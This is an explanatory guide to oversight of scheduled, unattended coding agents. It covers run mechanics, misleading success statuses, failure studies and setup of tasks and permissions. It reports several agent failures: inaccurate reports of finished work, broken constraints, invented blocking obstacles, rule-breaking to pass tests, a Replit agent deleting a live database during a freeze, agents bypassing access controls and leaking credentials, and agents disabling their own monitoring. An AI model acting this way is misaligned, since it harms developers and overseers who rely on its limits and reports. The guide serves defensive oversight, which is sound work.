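# Oversight of Coding Agents That Run Without a Developer Present

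## What an unattended coding agent is and what happens in one run

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and decides its own next step until it stops. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. Developers at first used such agents interactively, typing a request into a terminal, watching the changes appear and approving them. *Codex CLI Automations and Scheduled Tasks* (Vaughan, 2026) describes background work without that supervision as the second generation of these tools.

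An unattended run is one execution of an agent, from start to exit. A schedule or some other trigger starts it, and no developer watches it or responds to the agent. The jobs tend to be repetitive. Anthropic's examples include sorting newly reported issues every weeknight, drafting a fix when a monitoring system raises an alert, and checking weekly whether the documentation still matches the code.

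### The agent and the code it works on

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, starts and stops the model and supplies its instructions, files and tools. When the model outputs a request to run a command, the harness runs the command and adds the result to the conversation. The model then produces its next step from the whole conversation so far. The harness also records every such tool call and its result in the action log.

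A session is one continuous conversation between a model and its tools, and a new session starts with nothing from earlier ones. A long session can exceed the context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once, so harnesses commonly replace the older part of the conversation with a summary.

The remaining terms come from ordinary software development. A repository is a project's files and the history of changes to them. A commit is one saved set of changes in that history. A branch is a separate line of commits, which lets someone work without changing the main version. A worktree is an extra folder attached to the same repository, usually on its own branch, so that two pieces of work do not overwrite each other's files. A pull request is a proposal to merge one branch into another, with a page where others can read and comment on the changes. A test suite is a collection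 of small programs that run the project's code and compare the results with the expected ones. Continuous integration (CI) is a service that runs the test suite and other checks automatically when someone proposes or merges a change.

### One nightly run

Suppose a shop's software uses an outdated date library in 40 files, and a developer sets up a nightly run to replace it in a few files at a time. The example is invented, but the run works the way Anthropic documents for Claude Code's cloud service.

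The schedule starts the run at 02:07 rather than on the hour, because runs set for exactly the hour can start several minutes late. The service opens a new session and passes it the prompt that the developer saved weeks ago. It then clones the repository, downloading a fresh copy from the code-hosting site GitHub. The copy starts from the default branch unless the prompt names another.

The agent reads its instructions and then the state file, which persists between runs and records what was attempted, what passed and what is still open. Without it, the agent would have to work out from the code alone which of the 40 files earlier runs had dealt with. Claude Code pushes its work to a new branch whose name begins with "claude/", unless the prompt directs it elsewhere. If last night's run updated the state file on such a branch and nobody has merged it, tonight's run starts from a fresh clone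 of the default branch and reads the old version.

The agent edits one file, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again. Each step is a tool call that goes through the harness. Once the tests pass for three files, the agent updates the state file, commits, pushes the branch and opens a pull request. It then writes the work report, an account of what it did and found. The session ends because this final message contains no tool call for the harness to execute, and at that point only the model has judged that the work is finished.

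In the morning the developer finds a pull request, a report and a new row in a list of past runs. The commits carry the developer's name because a cloud task uses the GitHub account of the person who created it.

### Ways of scheduling a run

Product names in this area have changed during 2026, and older guides use the old ones. Anthropic used to call its cloud scheduled tasks "routines", and the feature's web address and parts of its interface still use that word. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, notes that OpenAI's ChatGPT desktop app used to be called Codex. OpenAI still uses the name Codex for its coding agent, and calls the agent's scheduled runs "automations". ChatGPT also has scheduled tasks, a separate feature for reminders, monitoring and other recurring work (OpenAI, *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*).

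A developer can put the schedule in a cloud service, a desktop application, the computer's operating system or a CI service. Claude Code's `/loop` command can also repeat a prompt inside an open session.

| Way of scheduling | Where the agent runs | What it can reach | What happens to a missed run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code cloud task | Anthropic's servers, or an organization's own environment | A fresh clone, plus the network hosts and outside services in the task's settings | If the GitHub connection lapses, the service skips runs, and after 72 hours it turns the task off |
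| Claude Code desktop task | The developer's computer, awake and with the app open | Local files, including uncommitted changes, or a separate worktree | One catch-up run, for the latest missed time in the past seven days |
| `/loop` | An open session on the developer's computer | Whatever that session can reach | No catch-up; if the session was busy, the prompt fires once when it is free |
| Codex automation in the app | The developer's computer, with the app running | The local project or a worktree, within Codex's limits | OpenAI documents no catch-up rule |
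| Operating-system scheduler, such as cron | Whichever machine holds the schedule | Whatever the user account and the agent's settings allow | Plain cron skips it; some other schedulers run it later |
| CI service | Usually a temporary machine from the CI provider | A copy of the repository and the credentials in the job's configuration | Depends on the provider |

An operating system's scheduler can start Codex with the command `codex exec`, which Vaughan describes as Codex's second path for unattended work, alongside the app. For scheduling through CI, Anthropic names GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, as one option that does not depend on an open session.

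Under the catch-up rule for desktop tasks, the app can replace several missed runs with one. In Anthropic's example, a daily task misses six days because the computer is off, and the app starts it once when the computer wakes. If the prompt is to review the last 24 hours of commits, that run covers one day and the other five are never reviewed. A prompt to review everything since the last run avoids this gap, provided that a file records when the last run was. A task set for 9 a.m. may also start at 11 p.m. if the computer slept all day, and Anthropic suggests writing the prompt with that in mind. The app also skips a run if the previous run of the same task is still going, and it records the reason in the task's history.

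Cloud tasks do not depend on a laptop, but they can still miss runs. GitHub events above an hourly cap do not start a run, and once the account reaches its usage limit, the service rejects further runs unless the organization pays for the excess.

When the Codex app launched, Willison observed that its automations ran only while the laptop was on and that OpenAI had promised a cloud version. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Automations* still lists a running app and a project on disk as requirements. On September 30, 2026, *Meet the all new Codex Cloud* (VeitB, 2026) announced cloud environments in which Codex keeps working with the laptop off. The announcement covers tasks that a developer starts and then follows from a phone, so anyone who relies on a nightly Codex automation should still check where it runs.

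Some scheduled runs continue an existing session. `/loop` returns to the same conversation each time, and so do OpenAI's "thread automations", which are for following one continuing task. These keep their earlier context, but the conversation grows with every return.

### What goes missing when the developer leaves

In an approval prompt, the harness shows a command the agent wants to run, and the developer allows or refuses it. In an interactive session, the developer answers in a second or two. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation separates two controls behind these prompts. The operating system enforces a sandbox that limits what the agent can access or change, and an approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. When no developer is present, the harness can let the action fail, let software decide, or wait.

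Codex automations mostly take the first course. They run with the approval policy set to "never" wherever the organization permits it, according to OpenAI, and a tool call that needs more access than the sandbox allows fails. The agent receives an error and must then try another route or give up. Few calls fail this way under the "full access" setting, which lets Codex change files, run commands and use the network without asking. OpenAI describes this as an elevated risk.

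Claude Code's cloud tasks start in what Anthropic calls auto mode, in which a second model, a classifier, allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need approval. Some actions still produce a prompt, as does a series of repeated blocks, and the run then waits until someone answers. This has changed since April 2026, when the comparison table in Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Code Desktop* listed cloud tasks as having no permission prompts. A developer who set up a task on that understanding could wake to find that the run has been waiting since 02:20. Desktop tasks can stall in the same way, and Anthropic advises starting each new task once by hand and approving the tools it will need.

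An unattended agent also has nobody to answer its questions. Suppose one of the 40 files prints invoice dates in local time, but a test expects universal time. Either the file or the test could be wrong. A developer at the keyboard would know which, or would know whom to ask. Without one, the agent can record the file as blocked and move on, or it can pick an interpretation, which it will probably also apply to later files. For this reason, Anthropic tells users to write a self-contained prompt that states explicitly what success looks like. Claude Code treats the saved prompt as the assignment, but not as live consent to particular actions during the run.

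The third loss is the chance to correct the agent mid-task. A developer watching the first file change can interrupt after one wrong edit. If the agent makes the same mistake at 02:15 while the developer is asleep, the error may have spread to a dozen files by 04:00, with tests rewritten to match. Both companies let developers open a cloud session and redirect it while it runs, but doing so overnight would require staying awake, which unattended runs are meant to avoid.

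Oversight of an unattended run therefore has to happen at other times. Before the run, the developer chooses the task, writes the prompt and decides what the agent can access. During the run, the only controls still operating are limits enforced by something other than the model. For example, the model may not follow an instruction in the prompt not to push to the main branch, but a branch protection rule on GitHub can block the push. Anthropic warns that even this rule will not stop a push if the connected account has the right to bypass it, as an administrator's often does. Preparation and limits can make good work more likely and bad work less harmful, but only checks on the agent's output after the run can establish whether tonight's three files are correct.

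### What a successful exit status means

The success or failure that a scheduler reports is separate from those checks. When a program ends, it gives the operating system a number called its exit status. By convention, zero means the program ended normally and any other number means an error. Schedulers and CI services read this number, and cloud products show a similar status as a word in a list of runs.

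An outcome of "Succeeded" means that the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure. Anthropic states that the outcomes it lists show "how the session ended, not whether Claude completed the work". Blocked network requests, missing tools and work the agent could not complete appear only in the session's transcript.

In the date library example, the replacement library might be on a company server outside the task's list of permitted hosts. The download would fail with error 403, and the agent would try twice more, report honestly that it had converted nothing, and stop. The run would count as a success because no process crashed and no connection to the model dropped. It would have the same status if the agent had converted three files correctly, if it had converted them badly and deleted the test that failed, or if it had misread the state file and concluded that nothing was left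 to do. The harness can detect a crash or an error in the session, but it has no definition of a correctly converted file.

Other statuses can also mislead. A session marked "Failed" may have pushed sound commits before it broke off, and a successful run's status changes to "Cancelled" if someone later archives its session. Codex puts runs with findings in an inbox and archives those with nothing to report, so an empty inbox could mean that the project is in order or that the agent didn't check it properly.

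A developer can find out what happened in a run by reading the session's transcript. Claude Code can also explain, for example, why last night's review did nothing by reading the run's log and summarizing the tool errors and refused permissions, although this gives the developer another account written by a model. A developer who schedules the agent through a script can make the exit status more informative by having the script run the test suite after the agent exits and return that result instead. The status then shows whether the tests passed, including any tests the agent changed during the night.

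## How runs go wrong when nobody is watching

Errors in an unattended run leave traces in the branch, the work report, the state file and the action log. Most occur when the model misjudges how much to attempt, what the developer meant or what it is allowed to touch. Others arise in the scheduler or launcher, sometimes before any model has started.

### Errors that developers catch when they are present

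Most of the evidence on how often agents make each kind of error comes from sessions with a developer at the keyboard. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions that developers had recorded between September 2024 and April 2026 and made public. The sessions came from 1,639 repositories and included agents in code editors and on the command line. The researchers used a language model to search each session for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. A second pass discarded episodes that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts read 200 of those and judged 93% to be genuine.

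The model then sorted the episodes into seven symptoms. An episode can have more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Symptom | Share on the command line | Share in editors | An example from the study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking a developer's constraint | 49.49% | 32.26% | Asked for a minimal database change to one column, the agent starts a full migration |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | 26.66% | 20.36% | The agent reports 10 of 10 tasks complete, and the feature fails on first use |
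| Misreading what the developer wants | 24.31% | 28.39% | Asked for pagination, the agent builds infinite scroll |
| Wrong diagnosis of the project | 9.30% | 12.78% | The agent blames outdated settings for errors in the project's own files |
| Faulty code | 8.49% | 22.89% | A new test expects the year 1961 where the function returns 1936 |
| Going beyond the request | 7.80% | 11.50% | Asked why one slide is in landscape format, the agent changes the format |
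| Malformed commands | 4.32% | 2.09% | The agent joins commands with a symbol that the user's shell does not accept |

Scheduled runs are more like the command-line sessions, where the main problem is agents breaking rules they were given. Complaints about faulty code are much less common.

In 90.50% of episodes, the only harm was the developer's lost effort and trust. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those the agent had exceeded an explicit limit on its authority, for example by rewriting the repository's history and deleting uncommitted work. But these figures come from sessions in which a developer could step in. In 91.49% of the 1,504 episodes with a resolution visible in the logs, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer pushed back. Agents corrected themselves in 2.99%, or about 45 episodes, and developers took over the work in the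 rest.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, but constraint violations and inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them. The growth in constraint violations holds for editors and the command line separately. The growth in inaccurate self-reporting is not statistically significant in either setting alone, so part of the overall rise may reflect the larger number of command-line sessions in later months.

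Tang and colleagues count an error only when a user objected to it in the conversation, so they can't count errors in a run that nobody watched. If an agent converted 40 files wrongly overnight and nobody replied, the session would count as error-free. The method also misses errors that developers fix without comment and errors that surface weeks later. The percentages therefore reflect what people notice and complain about. Measuring how often an agent's claim to have finished is false requires checking the work itself.

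### Attempting everything, or stopping too soon

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* reports that an agent given a broad request, such as building a clone of the claude.ai website, tended to attempt the whole application at once and ran out of context partway through. In the next session, the agent found a half-built feature with no notes, had to guess what had happened, and spent much of its time getting the basic application to work again. Summarizing the old conversation did not reliably prevent this, because the instructions in the summary were not always clear.

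In the date library example, such a run might switch all 40 files to the new library but convert the function calls in only 15. It would leave a large set of changes, a failing test suite and an outdated state file. If the developer doesn't look in the morning, the next night's action log will show the agent spending a long time on reading and repair at the start.

Anthropic saw the opposite error later in projects. A new session saw that earlier sessions had built several features and declared the whole job finished. The session has no memory of the original plan, and a working application shows little sign of the features still missing. The signs of this error are a short run, few commits and a confident report, while the state file still lists open items or a text search still finds the old library in 25 files. Asking the same agent to double-check may not help much. In later work on long-running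 harnesses, an Anthropic engineer found that agents tend to praise their own output even when a person can see it is mediocre.

An agent may also stop early because it appears to be running out of space in its context window. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it believed it was near the limit. Developers call this behavior "context anxiety", though the name needn't imply a feeling. Anthropic saw it in the same model and found that summarizing the conversation was not enough to stop it. Its engineers instead ended the session and started a new one with a written handoff, which works only if the handoff contains everything the new session needs.

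In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured the behavior using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of *n* disks between pegs. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so researchers can calculate beforehand whether a full answer fits within a model's limits. The team gave six models 270 puzzles with solutions of up to 4,095 moves, all of which fit. A panel of language models then searched the six models' reasoning for statements that the task was too long to complete.

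Giving up for this stated reason accounted for 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66.3% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 5.1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Models that expressed the worry overestimated the number of tokens (the word fragments models process) they needed by about 24%, while those that didn't express it underestimated by 19%. Expressing the worry was also associated with 15% lower accuracy.

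The researchers conclude that overestimating the length of the task contributes to the early stop, but they asked for the estimate only after the model had finished. A model that gives up halfway has used few tokens, so giving up could cause some of the overestimate. The puzzles may also be a poor guide to coding. Sonnet 4.5, the model that worried both Cognition and Anthropic, gave up this way in only 10.7% of its puzzle failures.

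All six models are now old, and newer ones may not need the same treatment. When Anthropic moved its harness from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, the early wrap-up disappeared, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the forced restarts as "dead weight" after that change. A developer who suspects an early wrap-up can compare the first files the agent worked on that night with the last. Careful edits at the start and placeholders at the end are a warning sign, especially if the session's token count was far below the context window's limit.

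### Guesses, broken constraints and extra work

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) calls an instruction underspecified when it leaves out the correct operation, its object or its scope. Tang and colleagues name such gaps as the cause of 44.10% of the episodes in which agents misread what the developer wanted. The agent usually fills the gap with something plausible, as with the infinite scroll in the table.

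When an unattended agent has a question, it has to carry on without an answer. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026), which describes a system for developing software from a written specification, calls this working "on credit", meaning that the agent builds on its own assumption and asks a person afterwards. The paper argues that the most a wrong assumption can waste is the work built on it. That is reasonable for code on a separate branch, which the developer can throw away, but much less reassuring when the agent can reach live systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* points to irreversible actions that agents from several companies have taken on production systems.

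A guess can be hard to spot because the agent's report may present its interpretation as the request. A developer who writes as Splicer gives a small example in *I Let Claude Code Run Unsupervised for 24 Hours. Here's What Happened*. Splicer left Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 15 maintenance tasks, including adding a logging call to a function. The agent put the logging call inside a condition, so it ran on only one of three paths through the code. The tests passed because they covered only the usual path. Splicer had wanted a log entry for every call to the function but had not written that down. The account includes the failures, but Splicer sells guides to this way of working, and a single run can't show how often such errors happen.

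Breaking a constraint is different because the developer did write the rule down. Tang and colleagues attribute 73.68% of these episodes to agents that received a clear instruction and did not follow it. In another 4.91%, a habit of the model overrode the developer's preference, such as when an agent added checks to a script that was supposed to stay minimal. Tang and colleagues use the first category for cases that no more specific cause explains, and the reason a model doesn't follow a clear instruction is often unknown.

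Long runs may make this worse. Splicer's task file set a priority order, but by hour 18 the agent was grouping tasks by where they sat in the code. It finished task 12 before task 7, even though Splicer most wanted task 7 by morning. Each task looked normal on its own, and the problem showed only in the order of completion. Constraints can also fail when agents misread instructions. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

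The evidence a violation leaves depends on what the constraint covers. If the prompt forbids changes to the tests, a list of changed files will show whether the agent obeyed. If it forbids a certain command, the files may look fine even if the agent ran it, so the developer has to search the action log.

An agent can also exceed a request without breaking any explicit rule. Tang and colleagues describe agents that made edits when asked a question, and others that added infrastructure nobody had asked for when given a narrow task. In the date library example, the agent might convert three files and also reorganize the folder they are in. This kind of overreach shows up as changes that don't match any item in the state file. Even if the extra work is good, someone has to review it, and the three conversions are harder to find among the other edits.

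### Invented obstacles and inherited errors

Telling an agent to stop when it is unsure avoids some bad guesses, but the agent can also be wrong about what is blocking it. Splicer told the agent to write a note in `BLOCKED.md` whenever a decision had more than two plausible outcomes. The agent marked three of the 15 tasks as blocked. The first block was justified because the right way to reorganize some settings depended on a product decision that Splicer had not documented. The second came from a badly worded task. In the third, the agent refused to update a software dependency because of a version constraint that did not exist in the file.

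A false report that a task is blocked looks much like a true one to the developer who reads it in the morning, since both give a specific technical reason. The developer can tell which it is in a minute by opening the file the report cites. If nobody checks, the task can stay blocked night after night, and later runs may treat the invented constraint as a fact.

Errors also spread through otherwise competent work. Anthropic used one agent to plan an application and another to build it, and kept the plan general on technical matters because a wrong detail could carry into all the code that followed. The first error can also be in the environment. *我讓 Claude Code 自己跑了五個月* (zhixuli0406, 2026), a Chinese-language account of running Claude Code unattended for five months, describes a case where the developer accidentally left one setting out of a list. Without it, an agent could not get its real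 credentials, so it switched to a fake backend meant for tests, completed the whole run there and reported that everything was normal.

None of that work reached the real system. The developer found out only while reading the logs for an unrelated reason. The fault did not show in the agent's report, but reading back a single record from the real system would have exposed it. The same developer describes a more common version of this failure, in which a tool returns an empty result and the model treats "no content" as "no problems".

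Tang and colleagues found that problems tend to recur across sessions in the same repository. After a session with at least one episode, the next session had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. Some repositories are probably just harder than others, so this doesn't prove that one error caused the next. Among consecutive sessions that both had problems, malformed commands had the strongest tendency to recur, at about four times the rate expected by chance. A wrong path or an unsuitable shell stays wrong until someone fixes it, so it will affect a nightly run every night. A wrong entry in the state file can carry an error into later runs in the same way.

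### When the tools around the model fail

*Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,864 bug reports about Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, all closed by December 12, 2025. The researchers traced 37.3% of the bugs to connections with other services or to configuration and setup, and 10.0% to the model's behavior. The second figure understates the model's part in failed work, because the researchers generally did not count an occasional wrong answer as a bug.

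Several of the symptoms matter more when nobody is present. Commands hung or ran too long in 216 reports (5.6%). A developer at the keyboard would notice and cancel such a command, but overnight it can use up the rest of the run. In 151 reports (3.9%), a status message contradicted what had happened, and in 45 (1.2%) the tool reported actions it had not carried out. These percentages are shares of bug reports, so they don't show how many runs fail. The study includes only closed reports, so many of the bugs have presumably been fixed.

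*Claude Code の定期実行が「成功」なのに何もしていなかった日の記録と、直した5か所と指示文のひな形* (oaoage, 2026) describes three scheduled Claude Code runs at a small Japanese company that did nothing on the morning of November 23, 2026. The run history listed all three as succeeded, but missing morning reports revealed the problem. The new sessions had no repository attached, so the agents had no project to work on. The company first added instructions for fetching the repository to the prompt, but the runs failed again the next morning. It then recreated all 13 of its scheduled tasks, and four of them stopped again on November 26.

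Even the people who run the service can have trouble locating the fault. In an early version of Anthropic's hosted agents, the harness, the session's record and the agent's working files all shared one container, an isolated environment on a server. According to Anthropic, a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a failed container looked the same in the stream of events that engineers could see. The company later moved the session's record outside the container, so it survives when the container fails.

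### A failed night, step by step

In *While the human's away, do the agents slip into foul play?*, Yuvanelis (2026) describes running a scheduled job that starts coding agents overnight, pushes their commits to a remote repository and writes a report. The job has to write a report even when there is nothing to do, so that a missing report would show that the job had stopped running. One night, the report arrived on time but was wrong throughout, including the headline.

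The agent's executable, the program file that starts it, had moved the day before, so the launcher couldn't find it and stopped with an error. The job checked once a minute whether the process still existed. The launcher was still running at the first check and gone by the second, so the job recorded a one-minute run even though the agent had never started.

The job then looked for finished work. Each agent had a new branch, and the job compared that branch's latest commit with the one on its remote copy. A difference was supposed to mean that the agent had committed work that still needed pushing. But a new branch has no remote copy yet, so Git, the program that manages the repository, returned an error. The script discarded the error and used the word "none" in place of the remote commit's identifier. No commit's identifier equals "none", so the job found unpushed work every time, even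 when the agent had committed nothing. It then tried to push from a worktree that Yuvanelis had deliberately barred from pushing. When that failed, it wrote that "work is committed locally but the push failed" and deleted the branch.

Two projects had tasks that night. Nothing marked a task as attempted, so both projects qualified again in each round and the job started new sessions for them. After six rounds of two sessions, the job reached its limit of twelve, and the report contained twelve false "push failed" lines. Yet the headline read "A quiet night" and stated that no project had tasks ready. The job chose the headline based on how many sessions it had started. Yuvanelis infers from the code that a separate process updated this count, so it was still zero in the part of the script that wrote the headline.

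A single check would have exposed each of these faults:

| Fault | What appeared in the report | Check that would have exposed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The launcher could not find the agent | Nothing about the launch error | Start the agent once with a trivial command before the first round, and stop if that fails |
| The job recorded an instant failure as a one-minute run | 12 sessions in 726 seconds | Record the exit status and the actual end time of each process |
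| The job treated a missing remote branch as unpushed work | Twelve "push failed" lines | Compare the branch's commit before and after the session |
| Attempted tasks stayed in the queue | Seven rounds, the last of which started nothing | Compare the task list before and after each round |
| The session count did not reach the headline | "A quiet night" | Compare the headline with the session count printed below it |

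A careful reader could have caught some of this from the report alone. According to the headline, there was nothing to do, but the next line listed twelve sessions. The twelve 60-second waits account for 720 of the 726 seconds, leaving six for everything else. But the "push failed" lines were already familiar, because twelve real coding runs had received the same message two nights earlier and nobody had questioned it. The job produced that message whether or not an agent had worked, so it couldn't show what had happened on either night.

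Yuvanelis recommends testing a job's status by setting up an overnight run that should produce a different status. A short script that reproduces the faulty comparison does this test in seconds. The script still reports that work was committed when it is given a command that doesn't exist.

The next night's agent wrote the fix, but the job was already running and kept using the old script until morning. The new script saves the branch's current commit before the agent starts and checks afterwards whether it has changed. If it hasn't and the session lasted less than 30 seconds, the job reports a failed start. The following night, the job opened its first two merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests), five days after Yuvanelis had rebuilt it to do so.

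The repaired check is still rough. When Yuvanelis ran it on a program that starts, succeeds and exits immediately, it reported a failed start. If an agent works for several minutes and commits nothing, the check reports that the agent changed nothing, whether it crashed, lacked a permission or correctly found nothing to do. If the agent does commit something, the check confirms only that a commit exists.

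## Preparing a run: the task, the permissions and the stopping rules

Before the first unattended run, the developer picks the task, defines what counts as finished, decides how the agent should handle open questions, limits its access and sets the conditions that end the run. Scheduled runs begin only after three trial runs.

### Choosing the task

The tasks best suited to an unattended run are those whose result a program can check, whose changes the developer can undo, and which raise few questions that only a person can answer. The date library migration does well on all three. A text search finds files that still use the old library, the test suite exercises the converted code, and the developer can discard bad changes by deleting the branch. Most conversions follow the same pattern, so the agent has little to decide.

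Setting up cloud servers is a poor choice of task for an unattended run. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up Microsoft Azure services for a 35 MB development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month without checking the size of the data or the price tiers. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. An ordinary test would have passed because the services worked. Deleting the database would not recover the money, and a person should have chosen the price tier.

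That case is one of 547 failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed by hand, after using language models to filter 16,586 issues from the public GitHub pages of 13 coding tools and models. All 547 happened during ordinary use, without an attacker. The researchers rated 326 (60%) as high or critical in severity. Over 65% of the failures occurred during bug fixing or during setup and configuration. About two-thirds of the failures in each of these two categories were high or critical, compared with less than half of those in documentation.

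The study contains only failures, so it can't show how often a bug-fixing task goes wrong. People are also more likely to report a deleted database than a clumsy comment. But the damage in the setup cases is a good reason not to begin with setup tasks. A cautious developer can start with a job that changes nothing, such as a summary of yesterday's commits. A failure there does little harm, although the job won't reveal much about the quality of the agent's edits.

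### Writing a criterion and a boundary

"Improve the codebase" is unsuitable as it stands. Almost any edit counts as an improvement, so the agent can stop after one renamed variable or rewrite half the project, and neither result is clearly wrong. The developer has to pick one improvement and write down an acceptance criterion, an observable condition that decides whether an item has passed. For the date library, the prompt could read:

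```
Task: replace the old date library with the new one.
Items: the files listed in the state file, at most three per run.

An item passes when the file still exists and no longer uses the old library, the full test suite passes with at least 412 tests run and none skipped, and no file under tests/ has changed.

Boundary: edit only the item's file and the state file.
Do not add dependencies, rename functions or reformat code.
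If an item cannot meet the conditions, do not mark it passed.
Report what prevented it.
```

The condition includes the words "still exists" because a text search for the old library would also find nothing in a deleted file. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) call this fault vacuity, meaning that a check passes because the thing it is supposed to test is absent. They found 47 faulty checks in their own published catalogue of agent tasks, all of which had passed review. One was meant to catch invented legal citations but recognized only certain citation formats, so an invented case in any other format passed. The minimum of 412 tests guards against a similar problem, because a test suite also passes if its failing tests are removed.

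The three-file limit stretches the job to 14 nights, but it keeps a misunderstanding from affecting all 40 files before anyone sees it.

The last two lines of the prompt give the agent an acceptable way to fail. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by writing code the instructions forbade. They could instead report the test. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke the rule. When the instructions added a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone broke it, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams whose instructions left that sentence out. A prompt that mentions only passing tests may therefore encourage the agent to pass them by any means.

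### Questions that come up during the run

The developer can tell the agent to handle an open question either by choosing a default and recording it in the work report, or by marking the item as blocked and moving on to the next. As a rough estimate, choosing a default loses less time when *p* × *W* is less than *B*, where *p* is the chance that the default is wrong, *W* is the time needed to redo the work built on it, and *B* is the time lost by leaving the item until someone answers.

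Suppose the agent has to choose the wording of a log message. If there is a one in four chance that the developer would want something else, and changing it takes 20 minutes, the expected rework is 5 minutes. Answering a question about the wording would take the developer about as long, and blocking the item would also delay the file by a night, so the default is better. A wrong guess about the time zone of the invoice dates could spread to 12 files that each take 30 minutes to redo. With the same one in four chance, the expected rework is 90 minutes, and the harm is far greater if wrong dates reach customers, so the agent should mark the item as blocked. However, if the remaining items depend on the answer, blocking one item at 02:20 can end the night's work.

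A recorded default keeps *W* small only if the developer reads the record before more work builds on the default. The agent also has to notice that there is a question. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, has a separate category for agents that answer an unclear request without recognizing that anything is missing. According to *CONTRA* (2026), methods that leave coding agents to decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. "Block if unsure" is therefore a weak instruction. Listing the decisions works better: the agent may choose names, comments and the order of work, but it must block if a choice would alter stored data, change a public interface or settle a conflict between a test and the code.

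The list of blocking decisions should stay short, because *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that agents' performance often levels off or falls as they ask more questions. An agent may also invent an obstacle, as in Splicer's run, so each blocked item should cite the file or error message that shows the problem.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, measured what agents leave out when they ask for help. They took 102 solvable repair tasks and damaged the working environment, for example by making the source folder read-only. In one version of the experiment, agents had a tool for handing the problem to a person. A language model rated 3,149 of the resulting requests, and nearly all of them fully described the obstacle and the help needed. But 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress. The prompt should explicitly ask the agent to report which changes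 it saved, what remains and which tests it ran.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

In July 2025, an AI agent on the software-building platform Replit deleted a live company database. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing the platform and posted about the deletion as it happened. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes to live systems. The Register reported that Lemkin had also told the agent not to change any code without permission (listed in the AI Incident Database as *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025).

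Lemkin seems to have believed the agent's claim that nobody could undo the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature covering database changes. A developer should therefore test rollback before the first run, so that nobody has to rely on an agent's account of whether it works.

The agent still had working access to the live database, whatever form the freeze took. An instruction in a prompt can only make a forbidden command less likely, because it is just part of the text from which the model generates its next step. *ContextCov* (2026) gives two reasons why agents break written rules: the model doesn't attend to the rule while generating code, or it prioritizes nearby code patterns or finishing the task. Al Hasan and Biswas found violations of instructions and constraints in 40.4% of incidents, making them the most common failure, ahead of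 destructive operations at 24.5%.

A limit in the harness acts after the model has requested a command. The harness checks the request against its rules and blocks any command that breaks one, regardless of how the model arrived at it. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, text in a prompt affects what the model tries to do but doesn't change what the program allows.

These limits can have gaps. Claude Code can open a file with its built-in tools or through a shell command, and the University of Vermont warns that a control on one route doesn't necessarily cover the other. A rule that stops the built-in tool from reading a password file might not stop a Python script from opening it. Al Hasan and Biswas recorded 100 incidents (18.3%) in which agents got around access controls, for example by using a relative path to leave their permitted folder. The firmest limits are therefore those outside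 the agent's machine, or those that remove anything the agent could misuse, such as a password.

Four settings matter most for a first run:

| Setting | Options, from loosest to strictest | How to choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working files | The developer's own folder; a separate worktree; a fresh clone on another machine | A worktree protects unfinished edits but leaves the agent on the developer's computer. A clone isolates more but needs its own setup. |
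| Main branch | Direct merging; a pull request that a person merges | A direct merge saves time, but a bad change can reach users overnight. Start with pull requests. |
| Credentials | Production; a test account; none | Use a test account with disposable data if the tests need a database, and none otherwise. |
| Network | Open; a list of permitted hosts; none | Allow the package server if the agent must install software. Block everything else. |

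The last two settings reinforce each other. In another incident from Al Hasan and Biswas, an agent debugging an authorization error searched the developer's computer for credentials, found some in a settings file and sent them out in a web request. Keeping those credentials off the machine would have prevented the leak, and so would blocking the connection. Anthropic advises removing connections to outside services when a task doesn't need them, because a new cloud task includes all of the user's connected services by default.

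OpenAI recommends the "workspace write" mode for Codex over full access. The agent can then change files in the project, and the developer can exempt particular commands from the sandbox.

*The Orchestrator That Runs My Repos Is Now Open Source* (Holloran, 2026) describes a looser setup. Holloran's agents maintain nine repositories in five runs a day with all permission prompts turned off. Holloran compensates by keeping production credentials off the machine, using a disposable database for each full test of the application, and merging every change personally. Some tasks begin with text from strangers, such as error reports, which could contain instructions aimed at the agent. For those tasks, before anything leaves the machine, a script checks that the changes don't touch deployment settings or other protected files.

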